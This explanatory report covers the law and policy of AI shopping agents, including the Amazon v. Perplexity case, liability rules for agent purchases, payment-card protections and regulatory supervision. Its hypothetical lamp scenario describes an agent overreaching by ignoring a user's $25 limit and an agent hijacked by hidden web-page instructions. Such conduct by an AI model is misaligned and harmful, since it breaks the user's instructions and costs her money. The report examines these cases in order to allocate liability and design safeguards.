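Privacy also makes fraud harder to investigate, because after a hijacking someone has to establish which agent acted for whom. The resident and the office could each keep a signed receipt, which would preserve the evidence without a central record of everything else she did. Many requests, such as looking up the price of a permit, don't require identifying whom the agent acts for.

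### Amazon v. Perplexity

A shop can verify a mandate and still turn the agent away. The leading court case on whether it may do so concerns Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity with a built-in assistant that can shop for its user. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025. Retail Systems' *Amazon sues Perplexity over agent-led shopping on its marketplace* reports that Amazon accused the company of entering customer accounts covertly and disguising the assistant's activity as human browsing.

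Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026, a federal judge temporarily barred the assistant from Amazon's site. According to *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, the decision meant an agent's access could be unlawful once a site prohibits it, even with the user's permission.

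On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted the ban. The outcome depended on who had "accessed" Amazon's computers. The assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *9th Circuit reverses injunction*, 2026). The judges held that the assistant is "a tool, not a person" and that the user was the one accessing Amazon. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) reports that they also worried Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary users to criminal liability. The Knight First Amendment Institute and the ACLU, a civil liberties group, had urged the court to reject that reading.

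The ruling concerned only a temporary ban, one kind of legal claim and the facts before the court, so it does not establish a general right to use an agent anywhere. The judges left open whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds, and noted in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users. Amazon might therefore take action against customers instead of Perplexity.

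It is also unclear how far the reasoning extends to Muse, which runs on a computer in Meta's cloud. In a comment on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman cites two older cases that support different answers. In the Cablevision case, a court held that customers made the copies on a remotely hosted video recorder because they pressed the button. But in 2007, Ticketmaster won against RMG, whose software helped brokers quickly buy concert tickets. Goldman expects courts to look more closely at how much a provider helps its users.

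On 10 September, the appeals court rejected another attempt by Amazon to keep Perplexity's assistant out, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies more on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Amazon had begun blocking Muse the evening before, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). Users saw a message that access by an "unauthorized AI agent" broke the conditions they had agreed to.

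Perplexity asked the trial court to dismiss the amended lawsuit. At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about tinkering by Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). By 1 December the judge had dismissed parts of the lawsuit but allowed the claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). The ruling did not decide whether Amazon would win those claims.

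### Both sides' arguments

Amazon says that apps that buy from other businesses should "operate openly" and accept a refusal. It compares them to food delivery apps, which it says respect restaurants' decisions about taking part. It also says Comet gives customers a much worse shopping experience. It objects that Muse doesn't identify itself, appears to store customers' login details, and bypasses the personalised parts of Amazon's pages. Meta says Muse cannot see passwords or payment methods.

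Perplexity replies that customers have a right to an assistant. It says Amazon does not believe in "your right to hire labor", according to Payments Dive. It also says that Comet keeps Amazon login details on the user's device, and that Amazon's real concern is advertising, because agents don't look at ads the way people do (Digital Commerce 360 (2025)).

Amazon has a commercial reason to keep rival agents out. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, said US customers who use Alexa for Shopping, Amazon's own assistant, spend 50% more per order than those who don't. As with Walmart's similar figure, the comparison doesn't show that the assistant caused the difference. Mint's *Amazon wants shoppers to use Alexa, not Meta's Muse* reports that Meta has partnerships with Shopify, Walmart and Best Buy, so large retailers have options other than refusing outside agents.

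Amazon's security concerns may be valid even though it also has a commercial motive. A shop that can't distinguish an agent from the customer will find it harder to spot a stolen account, so Amazon's strongest case is for requiring agents to identify themselves. But identified agents are also easier to block, and as long as shops can refuse any agent they recognise, developers have a reason to make their agents pass as human.

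### Who should control access

Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, ask who should decide whether a person may use her account through an agent. They define a delegation right with four limits. The user can revoke the right. The agent acts in her name and does not become a new account holder. The agent can do only what she could do herself. The right covers only how she uses the account, so it doesn't entitle the agent to the platform's data or to a special interface.

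Their economic model has a user, an agent provider and a platform. Each invests before they bargain over the gains. For example, the provider adapts its agent to the site, and the platform improves its fraud checks. They cannot settle everything in advance by contract, so whoever controls access has the stronger bargaining position once the others have invested. The model divides the gains by the Shapley value, which gives each party the average of what it adds to the deal across every order in which the three could join one at a time.

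To illustrate the rule with invented figures, suppose a shopping agent creates $90 million in value if all three cooperate, and adapting it to the site costs the provider $32 million.

- Under platform control, nothing happens unless the platform agrees. Each party is equally necessary and gets $30 million. The provider would lose $2 million, so it doesn't build the agent.
- Under user control, suppose the user and the agent can produce $60 million without the platform's cooperation. The platform adds $30 million if it joins last, which happens in two of the six orders, so it gets $10 million. The other two get $40 million each, and the provider builds the agent.

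User control creates a different problem. Suppose the agent also causes $20 million of harm to the platform and other people by overloading servers or exposing private data. The provider could prevent this for $5 million but has no financial reason to, because others bear the harm.

Zhang and Xu's third option, certified delegation, protects access only for agents that meet a standard. An agent must have the user's authorisation, keep auditable records, respect limits on how often it sends requests, and collect no more data than it needs. The platform may not refuse a certified agent just because it is automated, but it can still block uncertified ones. In the example, the provider under this option spends the extra $5 million and keeps $3 million. Counting only these costs, society gains $53 million, compared with $38 million under user control and nothing under platform control.

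The result depends on the numbers. For example, the provider would stay out if certification itself cost more than $3 million. A large company such as Meta could afford that more easily than a volunteer project like OpenClaw. Certification also needs an independent judge. If Amazon certified its competitors' agents, it could keep its veto by setting a standard that they fail.

Zhang and Xu present their simulations as illustrations, not as estimates for any real dispute. They don't think one rule suits every platform. An agent in a shop mostly saves its user time, but an agent in a messaging app also reads messages from the user's friends, who never agreed to that. Zhang and Xu therefore see more reason to leave control with the platform in messaging apps, and cite a dispute between the Chinese messaging service WeChat and the AI assistant Doubao as an example.

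### Boston's interface and the choice for public offices

If Amazon blocks someone's agent, she can shop elsewhere, but only her own city can renew her parking permit. A public office that blocks agents may shut out people who can't fill out its forms themselves, but one that admits every agent risks receiving fraudulent requests and, at times, more requests than its staff can handle.

Boston is experimenting with a governed layer between AI agents and its public resources, according to the Burnes Center for Social Change at Northeastern University. At present, agents that visit government sites read pages made for people and guess what to do. A dedicated layer can give agents reliable information and give the city a place to apply its rules. The Center's description doesn't establish whether the layer can tell an authorised agent from a hijacked one, or whether it reduces the load on staff.

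South and colleagues suggest that a site could use robots.txt to direct agents to such an interface at a separate address, where they would find the available services and present their credentials. The file can't force an agent to go there, but an honest agent would have good reason to, since a clear interface is easier to use than a web page full of menus.

For the parking office, the choices could look like this:

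| Policy | The resident's agent | An attacker's agent | Cost to the office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open access | Can renew the permit | Can try too, perhaps thousands of times | Low at first, high in a surge |
| Certified agents only | Can renew if it meets the standard and has a mandate | Needs to hijack a certified agent or obtain a mandate | Checking mandates, and help for people whose agents don't qualify |
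| Blocking | Has to leave the task to her | May pretend to be human | Detecting agents, and more phone calls |

Blocking is least effective against the agents an office most wants to stop, because they won't identify themselves. An office can reasonably give any agent access to public information such as prices and opening hours, where a limit on requests per minute may be enough. Renewing a permit calls for a mandate, because it involves money and someone's personal account. For decisions that are hard to undo, such as giving up a benefit, the office could ask the person to confirm directly, even if her agent's mandate covers the decision.

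A single office may find it hard to justify building all this. Suppose it handles 20,000 permit renewals a year and agents would submit 2,000 of them. If the office blocked agents, half of those 2,000 residents might phone. At eight minutes a call, that would add about 133 hours of work a year, probably too little to justify the expense of a special interface. A layer that the whole city shares, as in Boston, could spread the cost over many services. The office would still need its phone line for residents who don't use an agent and those whose agents it refuses.

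## Who is bound and who pays when an agent transacts

A mandate records what an agent was allowed to do, but it doesn't determine who loses the money when the agent does something else. Many users won't have a mandate, only a limit they typed into a chat.

Suppose a user writes "buy me a desk lamp, no more than $25", and her agent buys a designer lamp for $900. This could happen in three ways:

- Mistake: the shop lists the price as "900", and the agent reads it as 9.00.
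- Overreach: the agent reads the price correctly, decides that the cheap lamps look flimsy, and buys the expensive one anyway.
- Hijacking: hidden text on a web page gets the agent to order the lamp for delivery to an attacker.

If the agent made a mistake or overreached, the user has a lamp she doesn't want, and if it was hijacked, she has nothing. The shop has its $900 in every case and may have done nothing wrong. Her chance of getting the money back depends first on whether she has a contract with the shop, and then on whether her bank has to refund the payment. If neither helps her, she can try to recover the money from the provider, or from the attacker if anyone finds him.

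### Whether she has bought the lamp

If she had sent a human assistant with the same instruction, the law of agency would apply. She would have to pay the shop if her own conduct had led the shop to believe that he was allowed to spend $900, and she could then claim the money from him. If the shop had no reason to believe this, she would owe nothing, and the shop could claim from the assistant. An AI agent is not a legal person and owns nothing, so neither she nor the shop can recover the loss from it. Courts can therefore use the law of agency only as an analogy.

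Some lawyers have suggested giving AI agents legal personality. Seng and Tan (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence and Agents*, discuss these arguments and an Australian ruling that treated an AI system as an inventor, which an appeal court overturned the following year. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper on the law of England and Wales, raises legal personality as a radical option. Legal personality would help the user only if the agent had money or insurance, which a person or company would have to provide.

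Existing law mostly treats the agent as a tool. The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) is a model statute that every US state except New York has adopted. Section 14 lets programs form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions", in the wording of Minnesota's version, *325L.14 Automated Transactions*. A user therefore can't cancel a purchase her agent made just because she was asleep at the time. But section 14 leaves the contract's terms to ordinary contract law and doesn't mention agents that ignore their instructions.

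Section 10 of the same act lets a person undo an error she made while dealing with the other side's software, if that software gave her no chance to correct it. This probably doesn't help with the lamp purchase, because the agent made the error and most online shops show the total before the final click.

The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024, which countries can copy into their own law. Under article 7, an automated system's action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed otherwise. An unexpected result alone does not change this. The lamp order is therefore attributed to the user in at least the two versions where nobody else was directing the agent, and perhaps in all three.

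Article 8, which countries may leave out, softens this rule. The shop can't rely on the order if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the shop knew, or should have known, that she didn't expect it. UNCITRAL (2025) explains in the official guide that the article also covers interference by third parties, so it could apply to a hijacking. The condition about the shop's knowledge is hard to meet, because a shop that sells $900 lamps every day has no reason to suspect a $25 limit in a private chat, and people often send presents to another address. If the agent had shown the shop a mandate with the limit in it, the shop should have refused the order.

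Contract law also has a doctrine of mistake, which Singapore's Court of Appeal applied to trades between two programs in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange, had failed to update its security credentials, which cut it off from outside market prices, and B2C2's program sold Ethereum for Bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine wanted to reverse the trades, arguing that they were void because they were a mistake and B2C2 knew it.

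A program has no knowledge, so the majority asked what B2C2's programmer knew when he wrote it. He had not known of any mistake, and the trades stood. The dissenting judge would have asked whether a reasonable trader who saw the trades would have recognised an obvious error. IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper based on talks with over 20 members of Singapore's legal community, notes that both programs were deterministic. It is an open question whether courts would examine the programmer's knowledge if an agent could make choices that no programmer had considered.

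Neither approach would let the user cancel the purchase of a $900 lamp sold at its ordinary price. If a glitch had listed a $9 lamp at $900, the majority's approach would probably uphold the sale, because the shop's programmer didn't know about the glitch. The dissenting judge's approach would probably cancel it, because any reasonable shopkeeper would see that the price was wrong.

For many purchases, returning the goods is easier than arguing about the contract. Consumers in the EU and UK can usually cancel an online purchase within 14 days without giving a reason, so the user might lose only the return postage. US shoppers mostly depend on the shop's own policy. The EU and UK right to cancel excludes some things an agent might buy, such as hotel rooms for fixed dates and goods made to order. It is also of little use after a hijacking, because the user can't return goods that the attacker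 has.

### US debit cards and the meaning of "person"

If the user paid by debit card in the United States, Regulation E governs her dispute with the bank. It defines an unauthorised transfer as one that is initiated "by a person other than the consumer without actual authority" and from which the consumer receives no benefit. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2021) points out that the definition excludes transfers by someone to whom the consumer gave the "access device", meaning a card, code or other means of access to the account. The exclusion lasts until she tells the bank that this person may no longer make transfers.

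Under the regulators' official commentary, reproduced in Chan Robles' *12 C.F.R. Supplement I to Part 205*, if someone such as a family member or co-worker spends more than the consumer allowed, the consumer is liable for all of it. By this logic, a user who gives her agent a debit card and a $25 limit has to pay the full $900 if the agent spends that much.

Lawyers disagree about how certain this is. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) says it is "largely settled" that the user, not the bank, is responsible, whether she gave her details to a human or an AI. The Consumer Bankers Association, which represents US banks, says the existing rules have an "uncertain application" to agent payments. According to State of AI, an anonymous website, no court has ruled on the point and no regulator has clarified it.

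The word "person" is one source of doubt. The regulation, as reproduced by Lexaris, defines it as a natural person or an organisation, and software is neither, so a user could argue that the exception doesn't apply because she never gave her card to a "person". But if the agent isn't a person, then no person other than the consumer initiated the transfer, and it looks like a payment she made herself with a tool. The bank could also say that the relevant person is the provider, an organisation that received her card details from her. On either reading, she would probably have to pay for a mistake or overreach. She also has the lamp, which the bank may count as a benefit.

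Her case is stronger if an attacker hijacked the agent. The attacker is a person, had no authority and never received the card from her, and she got nothing from the purchase. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US consumer finance regulator, already treats payments as unauthorised when a thief has tricked someone into revealing a password. The bank could reply that the attacker never had her card details and that the agent paid with details she supplied. Courts would have to decide whether to treat tricking a person's agent like tricking the person.

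The Protecting Consumers from Payment Scams Act, a bill described by Alston & Bird (2024), would have clarified the wording by limiting the exception to a "natural person" to whom the consumer gave access. The exception would not have covered companies or software.

If the payment counts as unauthorised, how much the user pays depends on how quickly she reports the loss or theft of the access device. She pays at most $50 if she reports it within two business days of learning about it, and can owe up to $500 if she reports it later. Suppose the hijacked agent buys a lamp on Sunday, she finds out on Monday, and the agent buys another on Thursday. If she calls the bank by Wednesday, she pays $50, and the bank can stop the second purchase. If she waits until Friday, she owes $50 for the first lamp and could owe the full $900 for the second, but her total is capped at $500. If she doesn't report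 an unauthorised payment within 60 days of the bank sending the statement that shows it, she can lose everything taken after those 60 days.

The provider may have duties of its own if it also runs a wallet. The CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* explain that a "financial institution" can be any company that issues an access device and agrees to provide electronic transfers. Such a company must investigate errors its customers report, as a bank does. Whether an agent's provider meets this definition depends on how its wallet works.

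### Credit cards

A US credit card protects the user better than a debit card after a hijacking. She is liable for at most $50 of unauthorised use, however late she reports it, and many card companies don't charge her even that. She can also dispute the $900 before paying her bill. With a debit card, the money has already left her account, and she might not be able to pay her rent while the bank investigates.

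Credit card protections help less when an agent exceeds its instructions. The rules treat a purchase as authorised if the buyer had "apparent" authority, meaning that the cardholder's conduct made it look as if the buyer was allowed to use the card. Storing the card with an agent could create that appearance.

She can also ask the card company for a chargeback, which takes the money back from the shop. But chargebacks mostly cover problems such as goods that never arrive or don't match their description, and this lamp is as described. If she wins after a hijacking, the shop may lose both the $900 and the lamp. Chargeflow, a company that sells chargeback software, reports that Visa's rules of 24 October 2026 add duties for agent platforms but no separate process for disputes over agents' purchases. The shop and the user therefore have to fit their dispute into categories written for human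 shoppers.

### Payment rules in the UK and EU

Under British and EU law, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the way her contract with the bank provides. If she didn't, the bank usually has to refund her by the end of the next business day. She may have to bear up to €50 of the loss, or £35 in the UK, and she bears all of it if she acted fraudulently or was grossly negligent. The bank can't prove consent merely by showing that someone used her card details.

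There is no direct equivalent of the American exception for people to whom the consumer gave access. But users have a duty to keep their security details safe, and a bank might argue that giving them to an agent is gross negligence. This would be harder to argue if the bank advertised payments by agents.

The larger difference is customer authentication. For most online payments, the payer must prove her identity with two of three things: something she knows, something she has, and a physical feature such as a fingerprint. The confirmation must be tied to the amount and the payee. For a €900 lamp, her phone would normally show the price and the shop's name and ask for her fingerprint, giving her a chance to stop the purchase in all three versions. If she confirms without reading, she has probably authorised it.

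In the EU, online payments of up to €30 can go through without this check, and payment companies with low fraud rates can skip it for payments of up to €500. An agent could therefore buy a €25 lamp without the check, but normally couldn't buy a €900 one that way unless the user had put the shop on her bank's list of trusted payees. If the bank doesn't require the check, she doesn't pay for an unauthorised purchase unless she acted fraudulently.

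This makes a large accidental purchase less likely than in the United States, where no general rule requires such a check. It also often stops an agent in Europe from finishing a large purchase while its user is asleep. But a limit on each payment doesn't keep small losses from adding up. An agent that misunderstands "buy lamps for the office" could make several €29 purchases before the bank asks for a fingerprint.

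### Singapore's position on users

According to CNA, the three Singaporean agencies that published advice on personal agents in November 2026 say users "remain responsible for how they use AI agents, including actions taken on their behalf". The agencies add that users may be liable "depending on the circumstances and applicable laws".

This warning to consumers doesn't change the law or rule out that the provider is also liable. But it could hurt the user in a dispute, because a bank or provider could point out that the agencies told people not to rely on limits typed into a chat.

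### What the provider owes her

The provider's terms of service are the first obstacle to a claim. OpenAI's December 2024 terms for US consumers limited its total liability to the greater of $100 or what the user had paid for the service in the previous 12 months. Under such a limit, someone on a $20 monthly plan could recover at most $240 of the $900, and only if she showed that the company was liable.

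The lawyers in IMDA's working group worried that every company involved would disclaim responsibility and leave the risk with the user, who is often least able to understand it. Many countries limit such disclaimers in consumer contracts. Courts have also held companies liable for what their AI systems told people. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a discount, and rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. *Managing liability in agentic AI deployment*, from the law firm HHQ, mentions a more recent ruling that held Google liable for inaccurate AI search summaries despite a disclaimer. Both cases concern false information, so they only indirectly support a user whose agent overspent.

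If the terms don't block her claim, she could argue that the provider was negligent. She would have to show that it owed her a duty of care, fell short of it, and caused a loss of a foreseeable type. IMDA's paper distinguishes the type of harm from how it happens, and the law generally requires only the type to be foreseeable. A provider can foresee that an agent with a payment card will sometimes overspend, even if it can't foresee that the agent will misread a particular price. It is especially hard for a provider to argue that overreach was unforeseeable after OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of it.

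The user also has a good argument that the provider could have prevented the loss. The $25 limit was in the chat, and ordinary software could have compared it with the checkout total. This check would have stopped the purchase in all three versions, provided the attacker couldn't alter the limit. It would need care with instructions such as "about $25, or more if it's really good", which don't set a clear limit.

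Proof is harder. The agent's written reasoning might mention flimsy lamps, which would suggest that it had understood the limit and ignored it, but IMDA's paper warns that this text may not accurately explain why the model acted. Hiring an expert to examine the system would cost far more than $900. In some countries, negligence law rarely covers purely financial losses. An OpenClaw user may not even have a company to sue, because she runs free software herself and the author of a faulty add-on may be anonymous.

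Product liability doesn't require proof of fault. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it expressly covers software, including AI. A person has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but courts can presume either one when the technology makes proof too difficult. The maker can't exclude this liability in its terms. However, the directive covers only injury, damage to property and the loss of private data. The user might have a claim if the agent had deleted her family photos, but an unwanted purchase isn't covered, so for the $900 she has to rely on national contract and negligence law. The directive also exempts free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

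### Who should bear the loss

The rules lawyers have proposed can be compared by whether the person who pays could have prevented the harm, and whether that person can afford to pay.

| Who pays | Ability to prevent the harm | Ability to bear the loss | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Can set card limits and require approval | Often poor | Gives providers less reason to improve their agents |
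| Provider, regardless of fault | Can test agents and build in limits for all users | Good for large companies, poor for volunteer projects | Users may become careless or blame the agent for purchases they regret |
| Everyone at fault, in shares | Each can prevent part of it | Depends on the shares | Working out the shares may cost more than the lamp |
| Insurer | Can only set conditions and prices | Good for scattered losses | One shared flaw could produce too many claims at once |

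The provider can bear these losses more easily than the user because it can spread them across all its users. Suppose 2.5 million people each make one purchase a month through the same agent, and one purchase in 10,000 goes wrong by $900. The yearly loss is $2.7 million, or about $1.08 per user. The provider could add this to its price, and hardly anyone would notice. But if one faulty update makes every user's agent buy a $900 lamp on the same day, the loss is $2.25 billion. An insurer would probably limit its cover for such an event.

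IMDA's group was divided over making providers pay regardless of fault. Supporters argued that victims would get their money sooner and providers would build better safeguards. Critics said companies might face unlimited claims, and a careful company would be treated like a careless one. The group discussed narrower versions, such as capping the amount or covering only consumers. One company could also pay first and then recover money from others who were at fault. This would suit the lamp case, because the user cannot tell whether the model or the shopping tool misread the price.

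If a user set a clear limit and the agent made a mistake or overreached, a sensible rule would have the user bear the first $50 of the loss and the provider pay the rest. The provider can prevent such losses for all users at little cost, and the $50 gives users a reason to check what they can. A user who told the agent to buy whatever it chose would have a weaker claim. The rule would need an exception for volunteer projects, whose users would still bear most of the risk.

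Hijacking calls for a different split of losses, because more companies can help prevent it. The provider can filter hidden instructions, the shop can remove them from customer reviews on its own site, and the bank can query an unusual payment. The attacker should ultimately pay, but victims rarely find him. The bank already has a process for refunding other kinds of fraud, so it could refund the user first and then claim from whoever let the attack through.

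Some companies now offer protection voluntarily. State of AI reports that American Express has launched Agent Purchase Protection. Companies can offer such protection before legislators agree on any rules, but they decide what it covers and can withdraw it.

The European Commission's proposed Digital Fairness Act, published on 11 November 2026, would address consent more than losses. According to William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), when consumers first use an agent, they would have to choose whether to confirm every contract, only some, or none. They could also set a maximum price above which the agent must ask. The $25 limit would be a setting instead of an instruction in a chat. Whatever the user chose, an agent whose provider is paid for proposing a purchase would have to disclose the payment and ask before buying.

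The proposed Digital Fairness Act leaves the validity of contracts to national law, so who pays when an agent misreads an instruction would still depend on which of the 27 member states' laws applies. The proposal also doesn't specify whether the ban on manipulative design covers a shop that manipulates the agent instead of the consumer. The European Parliament and the member states can still change the text. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) reports that the act would apply 12 months after entering into force.

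### False statements to a tax or benefits office

Dealings with public offices have no equivalent of returning a purchase. Suppose a British user lets her agent prepare her tax return, and it leaves out £5,000 of freelance income because the invoices are in a mailbox it can't read. At a tax rate of 20%, she has underpaid by £1,000. She owes that amount plus interest even if she did nothing wrong.

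Any penalty depends on her conduct. If she was careless, it can be up to 30% of the missing tax, or £300. If she left out the income deliberately, it can be up to 70%, or up to 100% if she also concealed this. She pays no penalty if she took reasonable care. It is less clear what reasonable care means with an agent. Reading the summary and checking that it includes all her income seems a fair minimum, since she knows she did freelance work and the agent may not.

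American taxpayers sign their returns under penalty of perjury. In *Bunney v. Commissioner* (2000), the US Tax Court refused to excuse a man who blamed his tax software, which it called "only as good as the information one inputs into it". This reasoning fits an agent less well, because the agent finds much of the information itself. But the taxpayer still signs the return, and courts are unlikely to let her avoid the tax by blaming software. Article 10 of the UNCITRAL Model Law applies a similar principle to contracts, under which using an automated system does not in itself excuse breaking a legal rule.

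Suppose an agent is asked to check whether its user qualifies for a housing benefit, but instead submits a claim stating that she lives alone, although her partner moved in last month. She will probably have to repay what she wasn't entitled to. Fraud usually requires that she knew the statement was false or acted dishonestly, and she may not have known about the claim. A user may find it hard to convince a court that she was honest if she notices the payments and keeps quiet, or if she told the agent to "get as much as possible" and avoided reading the forms.

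Some people will use the agent as an excuse. In The Star's *Autonomy with accountability*, the Malaysian cybersecurity expert Foong Choong Fook warns that someone could later deny having signed a document because an AI agent did it. An office that handles claims faces the opposite problem when an attacker hijacks a user's agent, files a claim in her name and has the money sent to his own account. The user made no statement, but the office sees her login. A signed mandate or a record of what the agent did could help the office tell the two cases apart.

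Before accepting the form, the office can prevent some of these errors by showing the user a few facts, such as her income, who lives with her and which bank account will receive the money, and requiring her to confirm them herself. This takes her a minute and gives the office better evidence of what she knew. Someone who uses an agent because she can't read the form can't do this check. For her, a short phone call with staff would be better, though it costs the office more.

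## How regulators can supervise transactions made by agents

Consumer and financial regulators rarely deal with users directly, unlike a tax office, which has a user's form and can ask her to confirm her income. They write rules for businesses, and many of these rules work by making a customer stop, read or decide at a particular moment. An agent can complete all of these steps without the user being present.

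### Rules that assume a person is present

Suppose a user in Britain tells her agent to put £500 into a cryptocurrency. Since October 2023, rules from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) have required crypto firms to show new customers a risk warning, make them wait 24 hours, and test whether they understand the product. The agent reads the warning, waits a day and answers the questions correctly. The firm has followed the rules, but the user has learned nothing about the risk and didn't know she had 24 hours to reconsider.

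The table shows five kinds of rule with this weakness.

| Rule | What it assumes | How an agent defeats it | Possible replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information before a purchase | The buyer reads it | The agent reads it and passes on only the price | A short fixed list that the agent must show its user, such as total cost, contract length and how to cancel |
| Right to cancel within 14 days | The buyer knows what she has bought | For a service, the period can start when the agent signs, before she finds out | Start the period when she receives a notice |
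| Age check | The person who passes it gets the goods | A child uses a parent's agent, which holds the parent's proof of age | A new check for restricted goods, repeated at the door |
| Suitability test for investments | The answers show what the client understands | The agent supplies the right answers | A few questions the client answers herself, or a cap on what she can invest |
| Customer identification | The identified customer controls the account | The agent, or whoever hijacks it, controls it afterwards | A new check when payments change in an unusual way |

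Consent to the use of personal data has the same problem. An agent making a booking may click "accept all" because that is the quickest way past the banner, and the website then records consent the user never gave.

These rules don't work especially well for people either. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen found in 2014 that only one or two in every thousand people shopping for software online opened the licence agreement. An agent that reads all the terms and warns its user about a 24-month contract could protect her better than the present rule. Replacements that bring the user back into the transaction take up her time, so it makes sense to keep them for purchases that are expensive, risky or hard to undo.

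### Volume, speed, borders and missing records

The agent in the liability example has 2.5 million users who each make one purchase a month, or 30 million purchases a year in total. An inspector who checks 50 a day would review about 11,000 a year, or 0.04%. Volume alone need not prevent regulators from finding common breaches, because a random sample of 3,000 purchases has a 95% chance of including at least one breach if one purchase in a thousand is affected. If one in 100,000 is affected, the sample would need 300,000 purchases for the same chance, although the breach would still affect 300 purchases a year. Regulators will probably continue to learn of these rare cases through complaints, which will miss any breach that users don't notice.

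Speed is a harder problem. The same agent makes about 82,000 purchases a day. If an update causes it to misstate the cancellation terms in 1% of them, it will do so about 150,000 times during a six-month investigation. The regulator therefore has to be able to intervene before it finishes investigating. The consumer law package that the European Commission proposed in November 2026 would let the Commission order interim measures, according to National Law Review's *The Commission’s Consumer Package*.

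When a transaction crosses borders, it may be unclear which regulator is responsible. An Irish user's agent may run on an American company's servers and buy from a shop in Singapore. If the American company has no office in the EU, the Irish authority may struggle to collect a fine. William Fry notes that the package would require traders from outside the EU to appoint a legal representative there. The Commission could take over a case only if it concerned a large company and harmed consumers in at least two-thirds of the member states (18 of 27) with two-thirds of the EU's population. The Polish authority would therefore still handle a flaw that appeared only when people used an agent in Polish.

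Even the right regulator may lack the evidence it needs. The shop has a record of the order and the bank has a record of the payment, but usually only the provider has the user's instruction, the pages the agent read and the offers it passed over. Without these records, an inspector can't tell whether the agent made a poor choice because of a commission or by mistake. The provider may have deleted them, and privacy law often gives it good reason to. The proposals would allow inspectors to make test purchases and require explanations of algorithms. Courts and authorities could also order companies to disclose evidence, subject to protection for trade secrets, but none of these powers can recover records that nobody kept.

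### Money laundering and sanctions evasion

Banks have to identify their customers, watch for unusual payments and report suspicious ones. Criminals get around this by recruiting "money mules", people who pass stolen money through their own accounts for a fee. A hijacked agent could make its user a mule without her knowledge.

Suppose a criminal controls 10,000 users' agents. He sends each user $50 labelled as a refund, and the agents spend it on gift cards that he resells, moving $500,000 in total. In each case, the bank sees a customer it identified years ago receive a small refund and buy a gift card. With the victims spread evenly over 20 banks, each bank would have 500 of them and might notice that so many customers did the same thing in one week. He could make this harder to spot by varying the amounts and dates, but he would still need accounts to send the money from.

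There seems to be no public case of money laundering through a personal agent, and the documented cases involve simpler uses of AI. In November 2024, FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime unit, warned that banks were reporting more suspected deepfakes in identity checks. Criminals had opened accounts with identities probably forged with the help of AI, and had used the accounts to launder the proceeds of other frauds. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that North Koreans had used Claude to pass interviews for remote jobs at American technology companies and then to do the work, in breach of sanctions. They did not use Claude to move their wages.

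Sanctions screening compares the names and addresses in a transaction with official lists. It can fail even when no AI is involved. In 2020, Amazon paid $134,523 to settle claims by OFAC, the US Treasury office that enforces sanctions, partly because its automated screening had missed an address in "Yalta, Krimea". Screening can also miss a sanctioned person who buys through someone else. A sanctioned manufacturer can already ask a cousin abroad to order machine parts for him. With an agent, the cousin could contact 500 suppliers in an afternoon and buy from whichever asked the fewest questions. Nobody appears to have documented such a case, so this risk is inferred from what agents can do.

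A user could break US sanctions by accident if her agent picks the cheapest seller and that seller is on the sanctions list of the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC). She may be liable for a civil penalty, because OFAC doesn't have to prove that she knew. The agent's provider could prevent this by screening sellers before the agent pays, which is easier for the provider than for the user.

### The EU's AI Act and the Digital Fairness Act

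The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, binds companies that supply AI systems and people who use them professionally, whom it calls "deployers". Someone who has an agent do her personal shopping is not a deployer and has none of a deployer's duties. The Act's strictest rules, which do not apply yet, cover a list of high-risk uses such as credit scoring and official decisions about benefits. An agent that applies for a benefit isn't on the list, but the software a benefits office uses to judge the application may be.

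Article 50 is more relevant because it requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. An agent that chats with an internet company's support clerk should therefore identify itself as AI. An agent that fills in a web form may never interact directly with a person, so the requirement may not apply. The Act also requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess systemic risks and report serious incidents, but these duties concern the model rather than individual purchases. There appears to be no public record of a penalty under the Act for a personal agent's conduct.

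The proposed Digital Fairness Act deals with purchases directly. It would replace a 2005 directive, which the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) describes as designed for a market before personalisation and in-app purchases. Article 26 would bind any trader that offers consumers software able to conclude contracts for them, including a shop with its own assistant. Users could choose at first use which contracts to confirm, and could change that choice at any time. The agent would have to show them the key information about those contracts before they committed.

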